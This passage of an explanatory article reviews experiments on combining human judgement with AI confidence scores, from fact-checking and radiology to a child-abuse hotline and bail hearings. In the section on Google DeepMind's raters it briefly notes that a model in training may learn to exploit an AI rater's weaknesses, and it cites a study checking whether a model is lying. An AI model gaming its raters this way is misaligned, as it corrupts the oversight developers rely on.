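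The shape of $V$ also determines whether people should see exact scores. Suppose half of a batch scores 0.4 and the other half 0.6. The designer can show each score or show the average, 0.5, for all of them. If $V$ bends upwards, the average of $V(0.4)$ and $V(0.6)$ is higher than $V(0.5)$, so exact scores are better. If people reduced their effort so much at confident scores that $V$ bent downwards, showing the average would be better. The estimated curve bent upwards, so the best policy showed people the exact scores on the statements they reviewed and automated the other statements.

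### Five policies on the same task

Before the second stage of the experiment in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) publicly committed to the policies they would test. 2,000 new participants then judged eight statements under each of five policies in September 2024.

| Policy | Automated scores | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
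|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores shown, with automation | Below 0.33 and above 0.69 | The exact score | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Automation, no scores shown | Up to 0.39 and from 0.68 | 57% for every statement | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Three-level signal, no automation | None | 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Scores shown, no automation | None | The exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
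| Neither | None | 65% for every statement | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, with automated ones counted as zero. When participants saw no individual score, they saw only the share of true statements in the group they were judging. They never saw the automated statements, and the researchers calculated the accuracy on those from the scores. This calculation is sound for statements from the same database, but it does not test a gate on new cases.

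When a person had to decide every case, showing the score raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. The score contains the AI's answer as well as its confidence, so people who did not see it had no help from the AI. The gain therefore measures the value of AI advice. Adding a confidence figure to advice that people already see could help much less.

Once the gate handles the confident cases, showing scores for the rest adds almost nothing. The difference between 74.9% and 74.7% is well within the margin of error, and the true benefit is unlikely to be much above half a point. The remaining scores lie between about a third and two-thirds, where people's accuracy hardly changes, and a reviewer learns very little from a 55% score that a statement is true.

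When the scores were only advisory, people who saw every score and decided every statement got 72.3% right and took 45 seconds per statement. Adding automation to the displayed scores raised accuracy to 74.9% and cut human time by more than half. Full automation would have achieved 73.3%, slightly more than advisory use but 1.6 points less than the combination, so people still contributed something to the combined result.

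The predictions were close for every policy, which supports using $V(x)$ to compare designs without testing each one. The largest error was for people without scores, who did 1.6 points better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that statements on which the AI is confident are also easier for people. If so, the cases a gate defers are harder than average, as *READY or Not* warned. People without scores got 68.9% of all statements right, but only about 64% of those the gate deferred to them.

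### Why people did worse than the score

People could underuse a score because they distrust the AI or because they overrate their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues separated the two by estimating how much weight participants gave each source. A simple version of their model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b\,\log\frac{x}{1-x}+c\,\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

where $p$ is the person's final estimate, $x$ the AI's score and $s$ the probability that the person's own evidence would justify. If the two sources are independent, and true and false statements are equally common, the correct weights are $b=c=1$. The participants' estimated weights were 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for themselves.

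Suppose the AI gives a statement a 75% chance of being true, while a quick web search would justify only 35%. Combining the two with the correct weights gives 62%, so the answer is "true", but the participants' weights give 47%, which changes the answer to "false". Participants gave the AI almost as much weight as they should have, but they treated weak evidence from their own searches as strong.

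In the researchers' full model, correcting the distrust would raise accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, while correcting the overconfidence would raise it by 1.7 and weighing the evidence perfectly would raise it by 2.2. The participants' own estimates also suggest overconfidence: 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true, and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false. The researchers had not planned the modelling in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of policies.

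Participants also made less effort when the AI's confidence was higher, spending about 40% less time on a statement with a score of 1 than on one with a score of 0.5. Across all statements, showing scores reduced time, searches and use of outside sources by roughly a tenth. This supports the worry that a displayed 98% makes reviewers less attentive, but the harm was small. The model implies that the accuracy of people's own evidence fell by 2.7 points on statements scored below 0.25 and by only 0.1 points overall. Some of the reduction in effort was also sensible, since a search is less likely to change the answer when the AI is right nine times in ten.

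Participants' accuracy barely improved over the session, even though they saw the correct answer after every statement. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, participants learned to correct for an AI's overconfidence within fifty rounds, but they had no evidence of their own to overrate. It may be easier for people to learn what a confidence score means than how little to trust their own impressions.

If people weighed the AI's scores against their own judgment better, showing them the scores would be as accurate as the gate, though not as fast. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that software combining each person's stated probability with the AI's score would get 75.3% right, hardly more than the 74.9% from automation with scores shown. Exaggerating the scores, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did, looks less promising. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people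 took the inflated scores at face value. Once people learned to discount them, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for unexaggerated scores.

### What a stronger model leaves for people

Because $V(x)$ describes how people respond to a score, the researchers could estimate what would happen if the scores came from a better AI. In August 2026 they added a projection for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model at the time, on 5,000 of the statements:

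| Source of the scores | Full automation | Everyone sees the score and decides | Automation, with scores shown on the rest | Share sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With the stronger model, the best policy still sends 13.9% of statements to people, but it is only about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than full automation, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o. (The rounded figures in the table give slightly different gains.) Most of the deferred statements are close to the thresholds, where people are hardly better than the model. On average, sending a statement to a person raises the chance of a correct verdict by about three percentage points. At €5 per review, as in the coding example, a review is worth paying for only if a mistake costs more than roughly €175.

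Advisory use compares less favorably with full automation as the model improves. In this sample, letting people decide everything is slightly better than full automation with GPT-4o, but 3.4 points worse with GPT-5.6 Sol because people would overrule correct answers more often.

Participants never saw GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, however, so the projection assumes that people would respond to a 90% from the new model exactly as people in 2024 responded to a 90% from the old one. Someone who has seen the newer model succeed many times might overrule it less. The researchers also checked 20 of the model's supposed errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels. If that proportion held across all the supposed errors, the model's true accuracy would be about 95%, and the projection would be a poor guide to which of the remaining cases people could improve.

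### Conditions that favoured the gate

The experiment treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose accepting a false statement is four times as bad as rejecting a true one. At a score of 0.75, an automatic "true" has an expected loss of 0.25 × 4 = 1, while an automatic "false" has an expected loss of 0.75. The gate should then reject the statement, even though it is probably true, unless a person can do better. To judge that, the designer needs to know how often people make each kind of mistake, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. The method can weight the mistakes differently, but the thresholds of 0.33 and 0.69 apply only when they are weighted equally.

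The researchers also had tens of thousands of labelled statements to recalibrate the scores with, and they drew the test cases from the same collection. Few organisations have so many checked outcomes, and their cases change, as tastes did in Doku's film ratings. A gate that depends on a comparison as close as 81% against 79% could easily get it wrong.

Participants lost 35 cents for each mistake. Nobody had to explain a decision to the person it affected, and no wrong answer deleted a file or denied someone a benefit. The experiment therefore could not test accountability or irreversible harm, which are part of the case for advisory use. Few organisations would let software act on 69% confidence. They can still use the method, but they should estimate their own $V(x)$ and account for the harm their own mistakes could cause.

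Statements from Wikipedia are also politically neutral, and the participants were laypeople who had trained on five practice statements. Experts might know more things that the AI doesn't, or be better at judging what they know. Google DeepMind has tried routing by confidence with trained raters, and economists have studied how radiologists use an AI's probabilities.

### Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities

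In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first issued in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probability for each condition and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

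Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average, although seeing the clinical history did. The probabilities improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, whereas uncertain scores in the fact-checking experiment were almost useless.

The researchers explain that the radiologist and the AI both look at the same X-ray. Suppose a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspicious, and the AI reports a 30% chance of disease partly because of that shadow. A radiologist who treats the 30% as independent confirmation counts the shadow twice. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

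The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight. In the best-fitting model, they gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own judgement 0.88, compared with 0.8 and 1.6 for the fact-checkers. In the earlier example, with the AI at 75% and the person at 35%, the radiologists' weights give a combined estimate of 44%. This leads to the same wrong answer as the fact-checkers' 47%, but for a different reason. The fact-checking researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs take advice but overrate themselves. That is plausible, though the two studies also differ in the task, the AI and how people received feedback.

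If the causes differ, the remedies should too. A warning about overconfidence might help the fact-checkers, whereas radiologists would need to learn which part of the AI's estimate is new information. Without such training, the best policy in the radiology study assigns most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. For one common finding, cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should decide about half the cases, most of them without AI help.

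The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. They also calculated the best policy from the experiment's data and did not test it on new patients. Still, in both studies, using confidence to divide the cases worked better than asking people to combine every score with their own judgement. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) publicised an editorial in which Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, and the physician Eric Topol argued for separating the roles of radiologists and AI.

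### Exact scores and coarse ones

An organisation that must keep people in charge of every case can still choose how precisely to show the confidence score. In the fact-checking experiment, a three-level signal did as well as exact scores (72.5% against 72.3%). Reviewers may therefore do nearly as well with "high", "medium" or "low" as with a percentage, although the experiment showed the three levels as calibrated percentages, and words could do worse because they are vaguer.

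Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found that a coarser signal can improve decisions. They asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve applications from people who would repay on time and reject the others, and paid a 10-cent bonus for each correct decision. Some participants had no AI help, and some saw the AI's exact probability. The rest saw only whether it was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%, depending on their group.

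The 50% threshold worked best. Participants with this signal were 4 percentage points more accurate than those with the exact probability and 6 points more accurate than those with no AI help. They also decided about 7% faster than those with the exact probability.

Withholding information can help when people underuse it. Suppose the AI gives a loan applicant a 55% chance of repaying, and a loan officer with a slight doubt about the application sees the score and rejects it. If the screen shows only that the score is above 50%, the applicant is one of a group whose average repayment rate may be, say, 75%. The same doubt is then no longer enough for a rejection, and the officer moves towards approving the loan, which the exact score already supported.

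This works only if the officer's doubt adds little to the AI's score. In that experiment, the specialists' own judgement did not help predict repayment once the AI's score was known. The fact-checkers knew things the AI didn't, so the exact score was of some use to them. When Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the best signal for a designer who wanted people to agree with the AI, whether it was right or not, they again got a two-level signal divided near 50%.

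A coarse signal therefore mainly gets people to follow the AI, and a gate does that more completely. According to Dreyfuss and Hoong, the 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between decisions made with the exact score and ideal ones. Automation could have recovered the remaining 6 points or so in this setting because the people added no information. Their method is more useful where the law or company policy forbids automation. Users may also welcome it. Given a choice, more than half of the participants preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI help to the full probability.

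### People with AI compared with the better of the two

The fact-checkers' results fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' $g$, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone ($g=0.64$) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone ($g=-0.23$). In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision, so the evidence is mostly about advisory use.

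The outcome depended on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination improved on both ($g=0.46$). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own ($g=-0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
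|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The fact-checking result may not extend to every reviewer, because people who know a task well may also know when to overrule the AI. In the bird task, automating confident cases might have prevented valuable corrections. Checking this again requires estimating $V(x)$, since people who are better than the AI on average may still be worse on the cases where it is most confident.

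Whether the AI displayed its confidence made no significant difference to how well the combinations performed. This is weaker evidence against showing confidence than it sounds, because the analysis compares different experiments, whose confidence scores may have varied widely in quality. Still, it suggests that adding a confidence figure to a recommendation does not reliably improve performance by itself.

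Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. In the October 2026 results, which cover 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone ($g=0.53$) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g=-0.35$). Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects allow the second comparison. The researchers checked samples of the agents' work but describe these checks as small.

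Combinations of people and AI did better in studies where they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. A gate also divides work, but by case, and the analysis doesn't isolate that arrangement. Studies that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways. So the support for gating on confidence comes mainly from experiments that tested it directly, such as the fact-checking one.

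## Google DeepMind's raters and the confidence of their AI assistant

In the economists' fact-checking experiment, displaying a score added little on the statements that the gate left to people. A related Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), looked more closely at what reviewers should see in such cases. In it, people and an AI checked 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini had written in reply to users.

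Developers often use ratings like these to train a language model, adjusting it to produce more of the kinds of answers that people rated highly. If raters accept false sentences because they sound plausible, training makes such sentences more common. Developers also use ratings to compare models and to monitor those already in use.

As models write about harder subjects, people find their answers harder to check, and developers increasingly use other models as raters. Jain and colleagues still expect to need human raters, because an AI rater may have weaknesses that the model in training learns to exploit, and because only people can confirm that a model does what people want. But on a task where the AI is usually the better rater, adding people could easily make the ratings worse.

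### Confidence from fifty attempts

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model Google has since replaced, trained on examples from human fact-checkers. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict of "accurate" or "inaccurate". In one example, it rated as accurate the claim that strawberries supply a significant part of the vitamin C a person needs. It quoted one source that gives 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g of strawberries and another that gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg.

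The confidence score measured agreement among repeated answers. The system made 50 attempts at each sentence and discarded those in the wrong format, which left 33 on average. It then took the more common verdict as its answer. Because there were only two possible verdicts, the score was always between 50% and 100%.

The gate accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the majority verdict of human raters. The raters were 475 online workers without special training in fact-checking, who had judged all the sentences without AI help. Each sentence received five or six ratings on average. Trained fact-checkers supplied the correct answers.

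| | All 1,918 sentences | 1,638 above the threshold | 280 at or below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 92% | 60.5% |
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% | 82% | 71.3% |
| Combined | 89.3% | 92% | 71.3% |

The figures for the 1,638 sentences follow from the other two columns. (An appendix to the paper puts the human majority at 84.7% on all sentences, which is still below the AI.) The gain from routing is the share of cases deferred multiplied by people's advantage on those cases:

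$$\text{gain}=\frac{280}{1918}\times(71.3-60.5)\approx 1.6\text{ points}$$

The raters were less accurate than the AI overall but still improved the result, because their accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Jain and colleagues credit this partly to a well-calibrated confidence score. The gate, though, needed a score that separated the sentences the AI was more likely to get right from the rest. This score did so, as the AI was right on 92% of the sentences above the threshold and 60.5% of those below.

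### Whether the threshold works on new cases

Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold because combined accuracy was highest around there, then reported accuracy on the same sentences, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A threshold chosen this way partly fits chance features of those sentences, so the reported accuracy is likely to be somewhat too high. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, which suggests that the exact choice mattered little. The same threshold gave 90.3% accuracy with new human ratings collected later, but the sentences and the AI's scores were unchanged.

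Rishub Jain, one of the study's two lead authors, later led two studies that set thresholds on one group of questions and tested them on another. One of them, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception, with GPT-5-mini as the AI. Routing by confidence got 69.3% of the 952 test questions right, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The difference is about four answers, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from zero.

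The gain formula explains why the gain was so small. Xu and colleagues found that on the questions where the AI was least confident, unassisted people got 28.4% right and the AI got 37.7%. Because people did worse than the AI on these questions, deferring to them could not help on average. In the DeepMind study, by contrast, people had an advantage of almost 11 points over the AI on the deferred sentences.

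In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested routing on eight sets of safety questions, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or a model is lying. People and AI were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%, and often made different mistakes. Always choosing the correct answer when they disagreed would have given 78.0% accuracy. But the routing rules averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, even though the researchers counted only the rule that did best on the test questions in each configuration.

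In that study there was much to gain from routing, but the models' stated confidence was not good enough to capture it, with an AUROC of 0.73 for one model and 0.68 for the other. Shi and colleagues also fitted each threshold to several kinds of task at once, and the same score may mean different things in different tasks. The DeepMind gate handled only one task, and its score worked well there. Its result shows that routing by confidence can beat both people and AI, but an organisation can't assume that the method, let alone the number 0.62, will carry over to other work.

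### Ten displays for the deferred sentences

Once the gate has sent a sentence to a person, the organisation has to decide what to show them. The AI was less accurate on the deferred sentences than the people it was supposed to help, but its searches could still have found something useful where its conclusion was wrong.

Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, and eight saw different selections from the AI's work: search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The tenth saw an AI-generated debate over whether the sentence was accurate, with one output for each side. Confidence, where shown, appeared as a label and a percentage, such as "low (65%)". The instructions warned all assisted raters that the AI could be wrong.

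Without help, individual raters were right on 67.3% of the 280 deferred sentences. Search results with quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%, the only statistically significant improvement. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate, neither clearly different from accuracy without help. It was 69.8% with evidence, reasoning and a verdict together.

These averages hide large effects in opposite directions, so the researchers separated the sentences the AI judged correctly from those it judged incorrectly. They counted a display as causing over-reliance if, on the sentences the AI got wrong, raters did worse with the display than without help.

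| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the display's other two figures. The fuller display helped most when the AI was right but did great harm when it was wrong. Evidence without a verdict helped less when the AI was right but did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A rater who reads that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg of vitamin C can compare that with the sentence and draw a conclusion, which a verdict alone doesn't allow.

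In a further experiment, the researchers offered raters an extra hour's pay for every hour worked if they got at least 80% of their answers right. Raters who saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict still did much worse than unassisted raters on the sentences the AI got wrong. This suggests that asking reviewers to try harder is unlikely to fix over-reliance.

The evidence display's advantage over no assistance is less certain than it looks. Its p-value was 0.023, meaning that if the display had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in 2.3% of experiments. But the researchers compared nine displays with the unassisted group. If none had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be nearly one in five. The evidence display was also significantly better than only two of the other eight displays, the debate and the verdict with confidence.

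### Whether the confidence score did the harm

Jain and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's explanation, confidence and labels leads to over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict with its confidence did significantly worse than unassisted raters (p = 0.042), while those who saw only the verdict did not. But the two effects may be almost the same size even though only one is significant, so this comparison doesn't prove that confidence scores mislead reviewers.

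The researchers estimated how much each display changed the odds that a rater was right when the AI was wrong:

| What raters saw | Without confidence | With confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 16% to 29% lower | 30% lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 54% lower | 47% lower |

The paper gives no separate figure for the verdict alone, only a range that covers several displays. Adding confidence to a bare verdict may have increased the harm slightly, while adding it to the fuller display reduced the harm. Chance could easily produce either difference, so the experiment doesn't show whether the score helped, hurt or had no effect. The score did not prevent over-reliance, because raters who saw a wrong verdict marked as uncertain still did worse than raters who saw no verdict.

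A more likely cause is the verdict, together with an explanation that makes it persuasive. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern when raters saw no confidence score. They showed raters up to three possible answers from an AI, each with a short reason, in random order. On questions the AI got wrong, the raters' majority answer was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for unassisted raters. They did not assign people to the groups at random, so this comparison is weaker than the DeepMind one. Still, it suggests that removing the confidence score but leaving the suggested answer on the screen would not be enough.

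### What changed as raters gained practice

The second set of experiments had too few ratings per sentence for a reliable majority verdict. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the evidence display experiment, with all previous participants invited. At the 0.62 threshold, the AI and the majority of these raters together reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the AI and the original unassisted raters.

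The second group in this comparison had evidence, but many of its members may also have had more practice. A later wave separated the two differences better because the researchers tested unassisted and assisted raters from the same experienced pool at the same time.

| Wave | Help | Individual accuracy on deferred sentences | Accuracy of AI and raters combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | Not reported | 89.3% |
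| Second | None | 67.3% | Too few ratings |
| Second | Evidence | 73.3% | Too few ratings |
| Repeat, open to earlier raters | Evidence | 75.1% | 91.3% |
| Last | None | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Last | Evidence | No significant change | 90.5% |
| Last | Evidence, reasoning and verdict | No significant change | 89.3% |
| Last | The same with confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% |

By the last wave, unassisted raters did about as well as raters with evidence had done in the second. Evidence now improved the combined result by only 0.2 points, or about four sentences in 1,918, and raters did significantly worse with the full display, which included confidence, than with no help. Because unassisted raters had caught up, much of the two-point rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice rather than evidence.

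Practice is only the most likely explanation. The researchers compared the pool at different times and did not report how individual raters changed, so weaker raters may have dropped out. Some raters had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Whatever the cause, a display that helps new reviewers may be useless or harmful to the people doing the job a few months later. An organisation that tests its review screen only once, with new staff, could keep using it long after it has stopped helping. It should repeat the test periodically, with some reviewers working unassisted on the same kind of cases.

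The gate was more stable. Even with the most harmful display, the combined result in the last wave was 88.9%, above the AI's 87.7%. The best threshold stayed between 0.62 and 0.72 for every display tested.

### The same score in two places

The confidence score was useful for routing but did not measurably help the reviewers who saw it. The gate compares each sentence with all the others, so a score of 0.95 or 0.55 helps separate a group on which the AI is right 92% of the time from one on which it is right 60.5% of the time. Reviewers see only the deferred sentences, whose scores all fall between 0.50 and 0.62, a range too narrow to help them much.

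A low score could still have one use on the screen, as a warning to discount the verdict. Unassisted raters were right on 67.3% of these sentences and the AI on 60.5%, so a rater who disagreed with the AI should usually have kept their own answer. But the reviewer has to recognize that the verdict is unreliable and then give it little weight, which many raters evidently failed to do. Hiding the verdict avoids this problem. The reviewer loses some correct advice but keeps the quotations, which they can check one by one.

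The case for hiding the AI's verdict applies only to sentences the AI was unsure about. When the AI is more confident, it is right much more often, so following it does less harm. Jain and colleagues also found that, for these sentences, some other displays worked better than showing evidence alone. A team that wants people to decide every case might therefore need different screens for confident and doubtful cases. The team would also lose some accuracy, since raters who judged every sentence, even with assistance, were no more accurate than the AI alone.

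The gate does not catch errors the AI makes with high confidence. About 125 of the AI's errors were among the 1,638 sentences the gate accepted, which no reviewer would see. These were about three quarters of the errors left in the 91.3% result, so even perfect review of the deferred sentences could have raised that figure only to about 93.5%. Shi and colleagues recommend testing evidence displays on such confidently wrong answers. Evidence may help less there. When nearly all of an AI's attempts reach the same wrong verdict, the quotations it selects may well support that verdict too.

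## Risk scores at a child-abuse hotline and in bail hearings

The assisted raters in Google DeepMind's study worked from evidence the AI had selected. Workers at Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline can draw on the call itself and the county's records on the family. In 2016 the county began showing them a risk score as well. For a time a fault made some of those scores wrong, which lets us see how people with independent information respond to a system's errors.

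The hotline's number is a risk score, so a high value is a reason to act, whereas high model confidence is a reason to skip a review. The score is also a rank, and the maximum of 20 means that the child is among the 5% with the highest predicted risk, even if that risk is well below certainty. Nobody can check the score when the call comes in. In both cases, though, a person sees a number, a rule sets consequences for numbers above a threshold, and the person may disagree.

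### A default that needs a supervisor to undo

Allegheny County has to investigate some reports, such as those of sexual abuse. It can either investigate or dismiss less specific reports of risk, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool as an aid to that choice.

The first version combined two models. One predicted whether the child would be placed outside the home, and the other whether someone would call about the child again. Workers saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the family. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where an older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for another call, and a younger one scores 7 and 11, so the worker sees a 15.

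The "mandatory screen-in" label appeared when any child's placement score was 18 or more, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The score for the chance of another call did not trigger the label, even at 19.

This default fell between advisory use and an automated gate, because dismissing a flagged call took two people rather than the one needed to investigate it. It was also one-sided, since the county did not make it similarly hard to investigate a family with a low score.

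### What workers did with wrong scores

When a call came in, the tool queried county databases, and some queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with several earlier child-welfare cases could appear to have none. Some inputs also changed for ordinary reasons, for example when staff later identified a different person as the suspected abuser. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the scores workers had seen. They studied 11,802 reports from the 19 months before and 17 months after the tool was introduced, leaving out reports on which workers had no choice.

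The tool changed which reports the county investigated. The overall share investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many reports as its staff can handle. Among reports with a corrected placement score of at least 18, the share rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers still overrode many of the labels, and they overrode wrong ones more often:

| Reports displayed as mandatory | Investigated | Dismissed |
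|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 34% |
| Those with a corrected placement score below 18 | 57% | 43% |

The first row includes the wrong labels, so the true gap between right and wrong labels is more than nine points. Even so, workers investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged reports.

They did better when the score was too low. Among reports displayed at 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The results supported their decisions. Of the reports they investigated, the county accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate reports that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score appeared, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. A gate that dismissed every report scoring below 18 would have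 dismissed all those that the fault had lowered below that threshold.

Most of the errors were small, however. A "wrong" label may often have meant an 18 that should have been a 17, and following such a score was no great mistake. The study is also observational. The fault turned entries into zeros, so it mainly affected families that had entries, and workers may have investigated families with long records more often anyway. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not check this against the earlier period because they could not reconstruct the wrong scores the fault would have produced then.

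The results don't show that workers noticed the errors, either. A worker who never looked at the score would also have agreed more with the corrected one, since the worker and the corrected score both relied on the correct records. But workers as a group clearly did look, because the share of high-scoring reports they investigated jumped when the tool arrived.

### What the workers could see

People who solved logic puzzles with mislabelled advice had little other information. The hotline workers could open the county's data system, which still held the correct history. They had also heard the call, while the first version of the tool did not use the allegation as an input. The workers had learned to read the records before any score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

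The records and the call help workers catch different errors. A worker could use the records to recover information the tool should have had, and might learn from the call something that was never available to the tool, such as that a violent relative had just moved out. The fault mostly tested whether workers could recover the missing information. The corrected score is still only the model's estimate, so the study provides much less evidence about whether workers can tell when a model with accurate inputs is wrong about a family.

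The screen gave no reasons for the score. A list of inputs might have exposed the zeros, but workers who saw it might also have decided they didn't need to open the records, which would have removed the safeguard.

Structured records can omit much of what caseworkers write in their notes. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compared caseworkers' notes in Washington State with the ratings on a risk assessment form for the same cases. When the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no risk in 31.5% of cases. The two can differ for good reasons, but a model trained on the forms would lack the information in the notes. Caseworkers' impressions also have faults. A rating of how well the parents cooperated with the agency was among the strongest predictors of overall risk, but this rating may partly measure how well the family got on with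 its caseworker.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed a decision to match it. Their objection may accurately describe what the tool misses, or it may be a convenient reason to keep their first opinion. Caseworkers would give the same explanation in both cases, so an agency has to compare overrides with outcomes to find out which is true.

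### The second version and racial disparity

The county replaced the first version in late 2018. It dropped the model that predicted further calls, partly because repeated calls can come from custody disputes and partly because Black children are especially overrepresented among the children people call about. It also added a default in the other direction:

| Group | Condition | What the worker sees | Default | Share of referrals |
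|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Score above 17 and a child aged 16 or under | A label | Investigate, unless a supervisor overrides in writing | 24% |
| Low risk | Score below 11 and every child at least 12 | A label | Dismiss | 4% |
| Other | Everything else | The score | None | 72% |

Workers therefore see the number only when no default applies. For a high-risk family, they can't tell whether the score is 18 or 20, although knowing this might help them decide whether to ask for an override.

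Vaithianathan and colleagues found that the new model ranked cases slightly better for non-Black children than for Black children, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.74. They also found in hospital records that the odds of an injury were higher after a high-risk referral than after other referrals, by a factor of 1.89 for non-Black children but only 1.41 for Black children. As a control, they used cancer, which abuse does not cause, and found no strong link to the scores overall. But among non-Black children the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68, about the same as the 1.60 for abusive injuries, which weakens the support that the hospital records give the tool.

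De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the first version widened racial gaps in investigations. After it was introduced, the share investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises a later analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which found that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. Both findings can be true, because a before-and-after comparison shows only whether a gap changed, and an unchanged gap may have been unjust from the start.

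*Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a web page by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, describes the tool as still in use. According to the page, the score estimates the likelihood that a child will come to harm within two years, whereas the county's 2024 description refers to a judge removing the child from the home. Because removal is an official decision, a model trained on it may partly predict what officials will do, a concern that Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge.

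### Separating the score from the recommendation in Kentucky

Allegheny County introduced the score and the default together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the rise from 58% to 71%. Kentucky introduced them separately. Soon after an arrest there, a court officer describes the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decides within minutes whether the defendant must pay money bail to leave jail before trial. Defendants who can't pay may stay in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man who spent 83 days there because he could not raise $7,500.

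From March 2011, the officer could tell the judge a risk level based on a 12-question checklist. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, for example, and a conviction for a violent crime added one. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and judges heard the level but not the points.

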